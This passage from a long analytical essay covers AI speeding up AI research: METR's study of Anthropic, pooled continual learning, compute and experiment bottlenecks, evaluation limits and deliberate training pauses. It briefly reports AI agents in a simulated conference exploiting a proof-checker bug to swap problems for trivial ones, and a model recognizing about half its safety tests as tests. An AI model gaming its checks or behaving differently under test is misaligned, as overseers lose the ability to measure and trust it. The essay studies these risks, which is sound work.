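Less than two months after that calibration, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic had given it about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had been improving on its version of the capabilities index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain.

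The result surprised some specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Outsiders also could not see much of the evidence. The unreleased models made it hard to argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace, though one could still argue this from the public models alone.

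The study shows that AI can speed up AI research a good deal while people are still in charge of it. It doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since AI could double the pace of research once without speeding it up further. Self-sustaining acceleration would require progress to keep speeding up with staff and computing power held fixed, but METR was observing a growing company.

Staff estimates rose much faster than the index. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their speedup with the best internal model at about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier with an older model. A doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model was less than about five index points ahead, since 1.15 to the fifth power is about 2. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole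 company faster by the same factor. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests how much smaller the company's speedup can be than its employees'.

METR listed reasons its figure might be misleading. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Outsiders can't examine the evidence in detail, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. METR takes no payment for such work, which makes its estimate more credible than a company report, but readers still have to trust its judgment.

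METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop the progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

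### Narrow and broad abilities

These measurements don't show what kind of AI the loop would produce. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities appear in the returns condition. The loop could therefore pass the threshold as AI got better at making AI training more efficient, even if its ability to run a school or negotiate a contract improved slowly or not at all.

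They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would probably cover whatever a computer can check quickly, such as software, games and much of mathematics, because an AI can practise those millions of times without waiting for anyone. Broad abilities may depend on data that is slow to collect. If so, each improvement in algorithms would help them less than the one before.

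*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch, an organization that studies AI. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high index score evidently doesn't guarantee competence at an ordinary office job.

Drexler had argued for something similar in *Reframing Superintelligence*, though he saw it as a way to build AI, not as a limitation. AI research consists of tasks that a company can automate one at a time. One system might propose network designs, another write code, and a third run tests. Each would be a specialist, and the research process as a whole would improve itself without any single system that could learn everything. On this view, the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a general learner.

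The best objection is that some of the tasks may require general learning. Frontier research keeps producing situations that nobody has trained a specialist for, and so far people have had to notice when an odd result matters or the whole approach is wrong. The failures in Epoch's test are consistent with this objection. Drexler's process could therefore speed up research a great deal and still depend on people for those tasks, which would limit how fast the loop could run.

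### Two forecasts

Forecasters who have seen much the same evidence disagree by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", shortened its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

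In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published later the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts concern somewhat different events, but Erdil's probability is much lower even though he allows an extra year.

A commenter on Harris's summary cites a 2023 paper by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu as showing that growth can accelerate without limit even when ideas get much harder to find, so Erdil's distant date doesn't come from thinking that diminishing returns rule out an explosion. Erdil has also co-written work, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, on how a lack of good data could hold back AI's abilities. He may hold both views and still forecast a distant date because he expects the loop to work eventually but to be slow to reach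 broad abilities. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI research to lead soon to superhuman ability at nearly everything. The next models will be evidence for the slower forecast if they speed up AI research again but still find Epoch's office tasks difficult, and for the faster one if they improve at both.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

General learning is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Even if a general learner mastered AI research and a company ran a million copies of it, the returns condition could still come out at 0.8. The copies would then produce a burst of progress when they started work, perhaps a large one, but each doubling after that would take longer than the last. The definition of a general learner covers only how quickly an AI learns what people already know how to do, not how many good ideas remain or how hard they are to find.

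General learning probably isn't necessary for an intelligence explosion either. The loop requires narrow research abilities, which a company can train directly, as several are now doing. The current speedup at Anthropic came from models whose weights don't change as they work. It is still unknown whether such models can take over the rest of the job, which includes choosing research directions and recognizing what an unexpected result means. If they can't, an explosion without human researchers would require general learning, though researchers and models working together could still make rapid progress for a long time without it.

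General learning would make an explosion more likely, mostly by removing bottlenecks. An AI that could learn any research task would not leave half of the process unimproved, as in the example of the two training processes. It would also help turn narrow gains in ability into broad ones, since the same system could learn the other jobs.

The acceleration could also begin before a general learner exists and then produce one, reversing the order in the original claim. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, working only to raise benchmark scores, might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates its weights while in use.

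## One model learning from every job at once

If a model could update its weights as it worked, its copies could learn from one another's jobs as well as their own. Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this might produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if nobody improved the learning algorithm further. He imagined copies of one AI spread through the economy, each learning a different job the way a new employee does. Because the copies could combine what they learned, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world.

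In Patel's loop, the AI's design stays the same and only its experience grows. The AI therefore needs a general ability to learn on the job, but it doesn't need to be good at AI research. Good's loop, in which each AI designs a better one, might need only narrow research skills.

### How the loop would work

The loop has five steps:

1. Deployment: the developer puts thousands of copies of one model to work in different jobs. One handles insurance claims and another edits videos.
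2. Feedback: each copy finds out how its work went. A manager corrects it, a customer complains, or a program crashes.
3. Update: each copy changes how it works in light of the feedback.
4. Merging: the developer combines what all the copies learned into one model.
5. Redeployment: the merged model replaces every copy, so the video editor now also knows what the claims handler found out.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes one of several possible ways to do the merging, which the researcher Beren Millidge suggested. Specialized agents would do jobs and send what they learn back to a "hive mind" model. That model would absorb the lessons in batches by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce what others do.

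Developers already run a slow version of this loop when they train a new model on records of how people used the old one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027", expected the slow version to gradually become the fast one. In a reply to Patel's June essay, he described developers adding a training run on new on-the-job data every week, and eventually every day. For pooled learning to work as Patel imagines it, each copy would also need to learn about as much from a day's work as a person does. No released model had visibly managed this by December 2026.

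### Why people can't merge what they know

A company with 10,000 employees also gains 10,000 job-years of experience every year, but that experience is spread across 10,000 people. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay Patel published in January 2025, points out that nobody can copy and paste knowledge between brains, so teaching a person a job can take years or even decades. A person's skills depend on the connections between their neurons. No two brains are wired the same way, so a list of the changes in one would be useless to another.

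Copies of a model start with identical weights, so a change to a given weight means the same thing in all of them. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. Such a mind can take in and produce information faster, think faster, hold more in memory, and move from one computer to another. Its owner can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience directly. Pooled learning depends on these last two advantages, because sharing experience lets the copies merge what they have learned and exact copying lets the owner redeploy the result.

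The copies can also share gradients. When a network trains on an example, the algorithm computes a gradient, which specifies how much to change each weight and in which direction. If 10,000 identical copies each compute a gradient from one example in their own work, and the developer updates the model with the average, the model changes exactly as if it had trained on all 10,000 examples at once.

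Genewein and colleagues add that a model may not be able to learn how to decide just by watching someone else act. Suppose a doctor skips a test because the patient's daughter had already told her the result over the phone. A model trained on the written record, which doesn't mention the call, may learn to skip the test. Records from a copy of the model should cause less trouble, because they can include everything the copy saw.

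Copies can also share finished work, such as a proof, a software tool or a set of notes. Genewein and colleagues call improvement through accumulated data "memetic", by analogy with human culture. People have become far more capable over recent millennia mostly by building up knowledge and tools, since their genes change slowly. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero also improved through accumulated data. It reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing itself and training on the results, while its basic design stayed the same. But each game gave it a definite result to train on, and few jobs provide such clear feedback.

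### Ten thousand years of experience

If a developer put 10,000 copies of a model to work in the same occupation for a year and merged what they learned, the merged model would have 10,000 job-years of experience. If skill grew in proportion to experience, it would be 10,000 times as skilled as an employee with one year of experience. But people usually learn less from their tenth year in a job than from their first. If skill instead grew as experience to the power 0.3, an exponent chosen only for illustration, the merged model would be only about 16 times as skilled (10,000^0.3 ≈ 16).

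On the same scale, someone with 40 years in the job has a skill of about 3, so the merged model would still be far more skilled than any person. But the model's skill depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, it would be 2.5, less than the 40-year veteran's in the main example, and with 0.5 it would be 100.

What happens in later years depends on how many copies are at work.

| After | Skill with 10,000 copies throughout | Skill if the number of copies grows tenfold a year |
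|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 | 16 |
| 2 years | 20 | 33 |
| 3 years | 22 | 65 |
| 4 years | 24 | 130 |

With a fixed number of copies, most of the gain comes in the first year. To keep doubling its skill every year, the model needs about ten times as many copies as the year before.

Patel's argument is stronger for breadth than for depth. If the developer spreads the same 10,000 copies over 1,000 occupations, each occupation gets ten job-years. The merged model would then be about as good at each job as a person with ten years' experience, which isn't superhuman. But no person has that much experience in a thousand occupations. A model that had learned medicine, insurance and software on the job might notice things that no specialist would, and the example leaves out that benefit.

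The example also treats 10,000 copies working for one year as equivalent to one worker with 10,000 years of experience, which is too generous. If the developer merges the copies every evening, after one day the model has 10,000 working days of experience, or about 40 working years. But each of those days is a copy's first day on the job, so none of the copies has seen how a project that lasts months turns out.

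### Diminishing returns and rare cases

By December 2025, Patel was making much the same objection to his own idea. He expected the first 1,000 copies working as consultants to learn a great deal and the next 1,000 to learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't have been surprised if learning followed a power law in the number of copies, as it does in the example, where the first thousand copies raise skill to about 8 and the second thousand raise it only to about 10.

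How much this matters depends on the job. A doctor may never see a disease that affects one patient in a million, but a model with 50 million patients would see about 50 cases. The later copies might be worth much more in medicine or aviation, where rare events can be disastrous, than in consulting.

Patel also concluded in December that the first company to achieve continual learning would not pull far ahead of its competitors, because its first version would be crude and they would soon work out how to copy it. By August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he expected the leader's advantage to grow, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. He also expected companies to feel pressure to release their best models sooner. Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it, and during those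 months a competitor's released model could have been learning from customers.

A lead in customers is harder to copy than an algorithm, so the August view is plausible. But diminishing returns would limit the benefit of that lead too. With the exponent of 0.3, a company with ten times its rival's experience would have a model only twice as skilled.

### Merging the copies and paying for them

Averaging gradients is exact only while the copies have identical weights. Once each copy has changed its own weights for a month, averaging the weights can destroy what the copies learned. For example, suppose a network has two weights and does a task correctly whenever their product is 4. One copy might learn the weights 4 and 1, and another 1 and 4. Averaging them gives 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so the averaged model does the task incorrectly.

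Patel acknowledges that combining many separately changed models may be harder than updating one user's model, but he expects somebody to solve the problem eventually. Developers could avoid it by collecting the copies' records and training one central model on them. Each round of training could then erase older lessons, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Customers may not want to share their records either. A law firm would be foolish to let a competitor's AI learn from its cases. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. A malicious user could also teach the model a harmful habit that spreads to every copy. It would be safer for the developer to check everything the copies learn before merging it, but this would slow the process down.

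Giving every user a separate model is also expensive. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use the same weights for thousands of conversations at once. Patel estimates that an efficient batch for a model such as DeepSeek V3 is more than 2,400 conversations. Someone running a personal version alone might pay over 100 times as much per token. At that rate, running 10,000 copies with separate weights would cost as much as running a million with shared weights.

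This objection applies mainly to copies that learn separately. A merged model has one set of weights for everybody, which costs less to run. If the copies kept their new lessons in notes or small add-ons during the day, and only the central model changed its weights, the developer could avoid most of the extra cost. But this would work only for lessons that people can write down or fit into a small add-on, and Patel's saxophone example suggests that some skills won't fit.

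Learning itself might also need a lot of computing power. In another reply to Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, equal to more than 3,000 human lifetimes. An AI that used both data and computing as efficiently as a person does would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. But if it needed far more computing than a person to learn the same thing, the explosion Patel described might be much slower.

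### Practice on real problems

Other difficulties would remain even if merging were effortless. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that getting good at most things requires practice on real problems, which come up only as fast as the world produces them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data center would keep getting better at tests while learning little about the work the tests are meant to measure.

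Reed says AI companies have plenty of text about most jobs but few records of anyone doing them. Programming is the exception, because the text is the work itself. He compares training on descriptions of a job to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude writes good advice about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it especially well. Getting more out of each example won't help a model learn a job if there are no examples of people doing it.

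Reed doubts that simulations can supply the missing practice, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a job it doesn't yet understand. He notes that on a well-known programming benchmark, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up whether customers will like a new product, because they haven't made up their minds. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement may stall unless reliable feedback grows as quickly as the AI's abilities.

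The argument about missing data doesn't seem to apply to a general learner, which could learn each job on arrival, as a new employee does. Reed replies that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning algorithm was best. I think this is too pessimistic. Models have learned to master unfamiliar puzzle games without any contact with the economy, and Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests other tests of this kind, such as whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel also points out that good learning algorithms tend to work on problems other than the one they were made for. Researchers designed the transformer, the network behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for images.

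But none of these tests takes months of dealing with people, so Reed could still be right about jobs that do. His argument also makes pooled learning more important, because if AI can learn most jobs only by doing them, a company with copies in thousands of workplaces has data that an isolated laboratory lacks. The company still has to wait for that data. If it takes 18 months to find out whether a new product has succeeded, 10,000 copies that each launch one will get 10,000 results, but only after 18 months.

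### Would this be a singularity?

In the example, a fixed number of copies pooling what they learn produces one big jump and then slower and slower progress. Progress could accelerate only if better AI led companies to use more copies and so gather experience faster.

At an exponent of 0.3, doubling the model's skill takes about ten times as much experience. If each doubling also led companies to use ten times as many copies, every doubling would take the same time, and growth would be exponential. With only four times as many copies, each doubling would take two and a half times as long as the one before. With twenty times as many, each would take half as long as the one before, and under the formula, skill would become infinite at a finite date.

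The twenty-fold case can't last. Starting from 10,000 copies, four doublings of skill, a sixteen-fold rise, would put 1.6 billion copies to work. Soon afterwards there would be no more jobs to give them, or no more computers to run them on. Pooled learning could therefore cause a real acceleration for a while, but without better algorithms it would probably settle into rapid, ordinary growth.

Some other meanings of "singularity" are easier to satisfy. A model with ten years' experience in every occupation would surpass any one person in breadth, and its effects might be very hard to predict.

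The copies could also do AI research. If they pooled what they learned from thousands of experiments, they might find better learning algorithms, which would help with every other job. Pooled learning would then contribute to Good's loop, and the limits in the example would no longer apply, because they assume a fixed algorithm.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel originally expected continual learning to come first. In January 2025 he imagined a company run by an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The AI would send out specialized copies of itself and reabsorb what they learned. He was only 25% sure that such companies would work roughly this way. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as well as people do. In December he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

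That December, Patel also said he found it very implausible that AI companies would first train a superhuman AI researcher and then have it work out how to learn from experience, as some people expected. His reason was that the researcher itself would lack learning abilities that children have.

By October 2026 his forecast was much shorter. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes him as saying that systems able to match people at all mental work were "a couple years away". In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thought this would pack so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

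Much of the change came from mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proofs but showed little sign of asking profound questions. Patel replied that asking such questions matters less in AI research, where a lab mostly wants methods that work and doesn't need a deep theory of why. He also cited Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February.

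Patel has thus accepted the shortcut he rejected a year earlier, which Kokotajlo had argued for in his reply to the June 2025 essay. Kokotajlo expected superhuman programmers to speed up research so much that flexible learning, which might otherwise arrive in 2032, would arrive in the same year as the programmers. On this view, pooled learning would result from the first explosion rather than be a separate way to start one.

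Patel repeated his complaint about current models later in November, when he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. He thinks narrow progress in AI research will fix this, because the algorithms it produces will be general.

The mathematics is good evidence that AI can solve very hard problems when somebody has stated them precisely. It is weaker evidence that AI can invent a better way to learn, which the models in Epoch's October test had mostly failed to do. Ege Erdil, who helped develop the January 2025 essay about automated companies, still expected full automation to take much longer than Patel did. Someone can evidently accept that AI could copy and merge its knowledge in ways people can't, and still disagree with Patel's new date.

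## Delay from computing power, experiments and imposed waits

A laboratory that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips for their experiments. How much faster it progressed would depend on how far extra thinking could make up for a shortage of computing power. Some steps in AI research also take time however clever the researchers are, and companies or governments can deliberately add delays.

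### When a shortage matters

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company trying to keep costs down changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 for AI research and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory will use about 2% more computing power per researcher.

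A standard formula shows what this means for the amount of research. If both inputs carry equal weight,

research effort = (½ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × *L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *K* is the computing power available for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or artificial. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table keeps *K* at 1 and raises *L*.

| Labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
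|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1 |

When σ is 1 or more, extra labour can raise research effort without limit. When σ is 0.5, extra labour can at most double effort, and when it is 0, extra labour adds nothing. A value just below 1 still allows a large increase. At 0.9, effort is capped at 512 times its starting level, though a million times as much labour raises it only about 88-fold.

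With a ceiling on effort, researchers keep making discoveries, but it is much harder for those discoveries to speed up further progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when AI that can fully replace human researchers would set off an intelligence explosion if the number of chips stayed fixed. Their answer uses two numbers from the returns condition: the direct effect of better algorithms on the pace of further discoveries, and λ, the exponent that accounts for researchers getting in each other's way.

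- If σ is above 1, the direct effect and λ must add up to more than 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts, in proportion to labour's weight in research.
- If σ is below 1, the direct effect must exceed 1 without any help from λ.

A direct effect of 0.4 and a λ of 0.7 were enough for an explosion when labour was the only input, but not when σ is below 1, because only the direct effect then matters. Once effort reaches its ceiling, each doubling of algorithmic quality takes about one and a half times as long as the one before, so progress slows but never stops. Whitfill and Wu find a direct effect above 1 fairly implausible, because people could then have set off an explosion without AI.

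A scarce input would halt progress only if research couldn't do without it and the supply fell to zero. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Research could therefore keep speeding up as long as new chips keep arriving, even if σ is very low.

### Two readings of the same spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between people and chips from 2014 to 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. Over the decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the laboratories used much more of it per researcher. The simplest interpretation is that computing power and researchers replace each other easily,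 with a σ of about 2.6.

However, the experiments were growing too. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so laboratories need to run some tests at close to the size of their best models. In a second version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of experiments of this size that a laboratory could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

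An invented example shows how the same figures can support both answers. A laboratory starts with one unit of computing power per researcher, and a frontier-scale experiment takes one unit. Ten years later, wages haven't changed, a unit costs a tenth as much, a frontier-scale experiment takes 100 units, and the laboratory uses 100 units per researcher. If computing power is counted in units, its price fell tenfold and its use per researcher rose a hundredfold, so σ is 2. If it is counted in experiments, its price rose tenfold, because each experiment now takes 100 units at a tenth of the old price. The laboratory still runs one experiment per researcher despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

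Neither estimate is solid, and there were only 27 data points in total. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, only a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year, which in effect assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.6 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated computing costs differently.

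The disagreement is over how well small experiments predict large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, but an AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments would keep easing the computing constraint.

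Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still treated the question as open in September 2026. One of the figures they most wanted from AI companies was the split of research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, which would replace the assumed third with real numbers.

METR found a 12-fold speedup in staff polls at Anthropic and a 1.9-fold speedup for the company's models. The formula above gives a similar figure, 1.85, for twelve times the labour with σ at 0.5 and fixed computing power. The match is probably luck, since the staff polls were weak evidence, Anthropic's computing power was growing, and the 1.9 covers a period when most of the work relied on weaker models. Still, METR's findings are compatible with a severe shortage of experiments.

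### Steps that cleverness can't skip

Dario Amodei said in late 2024 that pretraining alone can take months on tens of thousands of chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Fine-tuning, internal tests and outside safety checks follow pretraining.

The length of a training run is the amount of computation it needs divided by the chips' combined speed. Suppose a run needs 10²⁷ operations and the developer has 300,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieving 40% of that in practice. The run takes about 96 days. If better algorithms halve the computation, training the same model takes about 48 days.

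Developers have mostly used such gains to train more capable models instead of finishing sooner, so a company in a hurry could choose shorter training runs. Adding chips can shorten a run only so far, because as models grow, chips can end up spending most of their time passing data to each other.

Work in the physical world is harder to speed up. Genewein and colleagues point out that there is a limit to how much AI can speed up chip manufacturing, and that even a very fast digital researcher has to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish. Chemical reactions have their own rates, and no simulation can model a new organism precisely enough over long periods to replace the real one.

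Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, each with something that might relieve it.

| Friction | What might relieve it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, data from AI itself, methods that need less data |
| Money, energy or chips can't keep up | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Today's kind of neural network isn't enough | New designs, perhaps found with AI's help |
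| Research gets harder | More AI researchers, and better ones |
| AI trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Nobody can measure general ability beyond the human level | Tests that AI writes, AI help for human judges |
| Society slows AI down on purpose | Economic and military rivalry |

They leave open which of these would hold up progress for years and which would only slow it. They are least worried about research getting harder. The chip industry took decades of training and hiring to increase its research effort 18-fold, but if the effective supply of computing power grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. This argument covers only the thinking, and the extra researchers would still need to run experiments.

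The idea that AI can't form new concepts is more speculative. If it is true, an AI would have to find new concepts in raw observations and check them against physical reality, so its intelligence could grow only as fast as experimental science advances.

### How much faster a better guesser can go

Physical tests also limit how much a superintelligent scientist could gain over an ordinary one. Luuk models research as a search in which an agent picks a hypothesis, tests it, and moves on to the next. With probability β the agent recognizes the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are worth testing, then

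chance that a test succeeds = β + (1 − β) × *r*

Suppose β is 0.1 for an ordinary scientist and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If 1 hypothesis in 100 is worth testing, their chances of picking a good one are 0.109 and 0.901, so the superintelligent scientist is about 8.3 times as fast. If half are worth testing, it is only about 1.7 times as fast, because even a random guess is right half the time. However rare good hypotheses are, the advantage can't exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

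An intelligent agent avoids wasted tests but still has to run the necessary ones. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed about 9 units of time to make every available discovery when a test took 1 unit, and about 900 when a test took 100.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent tests, and that every test takes a fixed time whoever runs it. But a better researcher might design one experiment that settles several questions, or run many experiments at once. The model also leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone. The ceiling of 9 follows directly from the assumption that an ordinary scientist has a β of 0.1. If β were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900.

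The minimum time is more convincing than the ceiling, at least where each test depends on the result of the last, as with successive generations of AI. Luuk accepts that progress can be very fast where all the tests are digital. AI research is mostly digital, but a full-size training run is still a slow test.

### Knowing whether the new system is better

An improvement loop also needs a way to tell improvements from failures. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. Developers already use up benchmarks faster than they can write new ones. Once systems surpass people, human answers are no longer a standard to judge them by.

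AI agents that optimize quickly also find the faults in a test. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. Without the objectors, the results would have looked like sudden mathematical progress.

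More computing power shortens some evaluations but not others. To distinguish a model that succeeds on 50% of tasks from one that succeeds on 51%, a tester needs roughly 39,000 tasks for each model. That takes a lot of computing power, but the tester can run them all at once. Finding out whether a model gets better at a job over six months takes six months, unless a simulation of the job is good enough to trust. Genewein and colleagues suggest measuring superhuman ability with open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but these goals rarely give feedback, so they would slow the loop.

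A laboratory that went ahead without good evaluations would produce new generations of models quickly, but it would be less sure that each was better than the last. It might spend months improving a model's ability to exploit its tests.

### Adding a wait on purpose

A deliberate wait also lengthens the generation time, as all these obstacles do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment, and said the delay would continue if the company wasn't satisfied by January. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

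Amodei also announced that each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable, though work on safety and security can start at once. He proposed a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Recurring waits matter more as the loop gets faster. The table is based on the assumptions that the first generation takes 180 days, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and no useful work happens during the waits.

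| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| Second | 90 | 104 | 180 |
| Fourth | 23 | 37 | 113 |
| Sixth | 6 | 20 | 96 |
| All six together | 354 | 438 | 894 |

The 90-day wait makes the first generation 50% longer, but it makes the sixth about 17 times as long. A fixed wait, like any minimum generation time, would also rule out singular growth. In Luuk's simulations, a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one in a digital setting similarly fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times when some steps needed slow authorization. The authorizations made less difference to the ordinary agent because it was already wasting so much time.

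### Why six weeks might mean three days

A real laboratory keeps working during an imposed wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

A simple calculation shows how six weeks can shrink that much. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research with the models it has, so it loses only the extra help the new model would have given. Suppose that model would make research 7% faster. After 42 days without it, the company would be behind by about 2.9 days' work at the old pace, which it would make up in 2.7 days once the new model arrived. If the new model would double the pace of research, the same wait would set the company back 21 days. On these assumptions, a wait delays research only a little while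 AI is a modest help, and much more once AI does most of the research.

Competitors reduce the effect further, because Anthropic's delay doesn't postpone a dangerous capability that another company would have reached first anyway. Amodei nevertheless called six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead, while the forecasters were measuring how far it pushes back the date when anyone builds something dangerous. Both can be right, and together they suggest that a company can give up much of its lead and delay dangerous AI by only a few days.

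Outsiders also can't confirm that the wait took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic's October filing to sell shares had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the company kept releasing products in the meantime. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to trust, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

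Even so, those 14 days could be worth the delay, because safety researchers can use the new model before capabilities researchers do. If the safety researchers find a serious flaw in that time, the company can fix it before the model influences its successor.

### The argument over longer waits

The case for longer waits starts with the pressure on companies that act alone, since every week of waiting gives competitors a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers later told the company that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it could recognize about half of their tests as tests, but OpenAI released it anyway.

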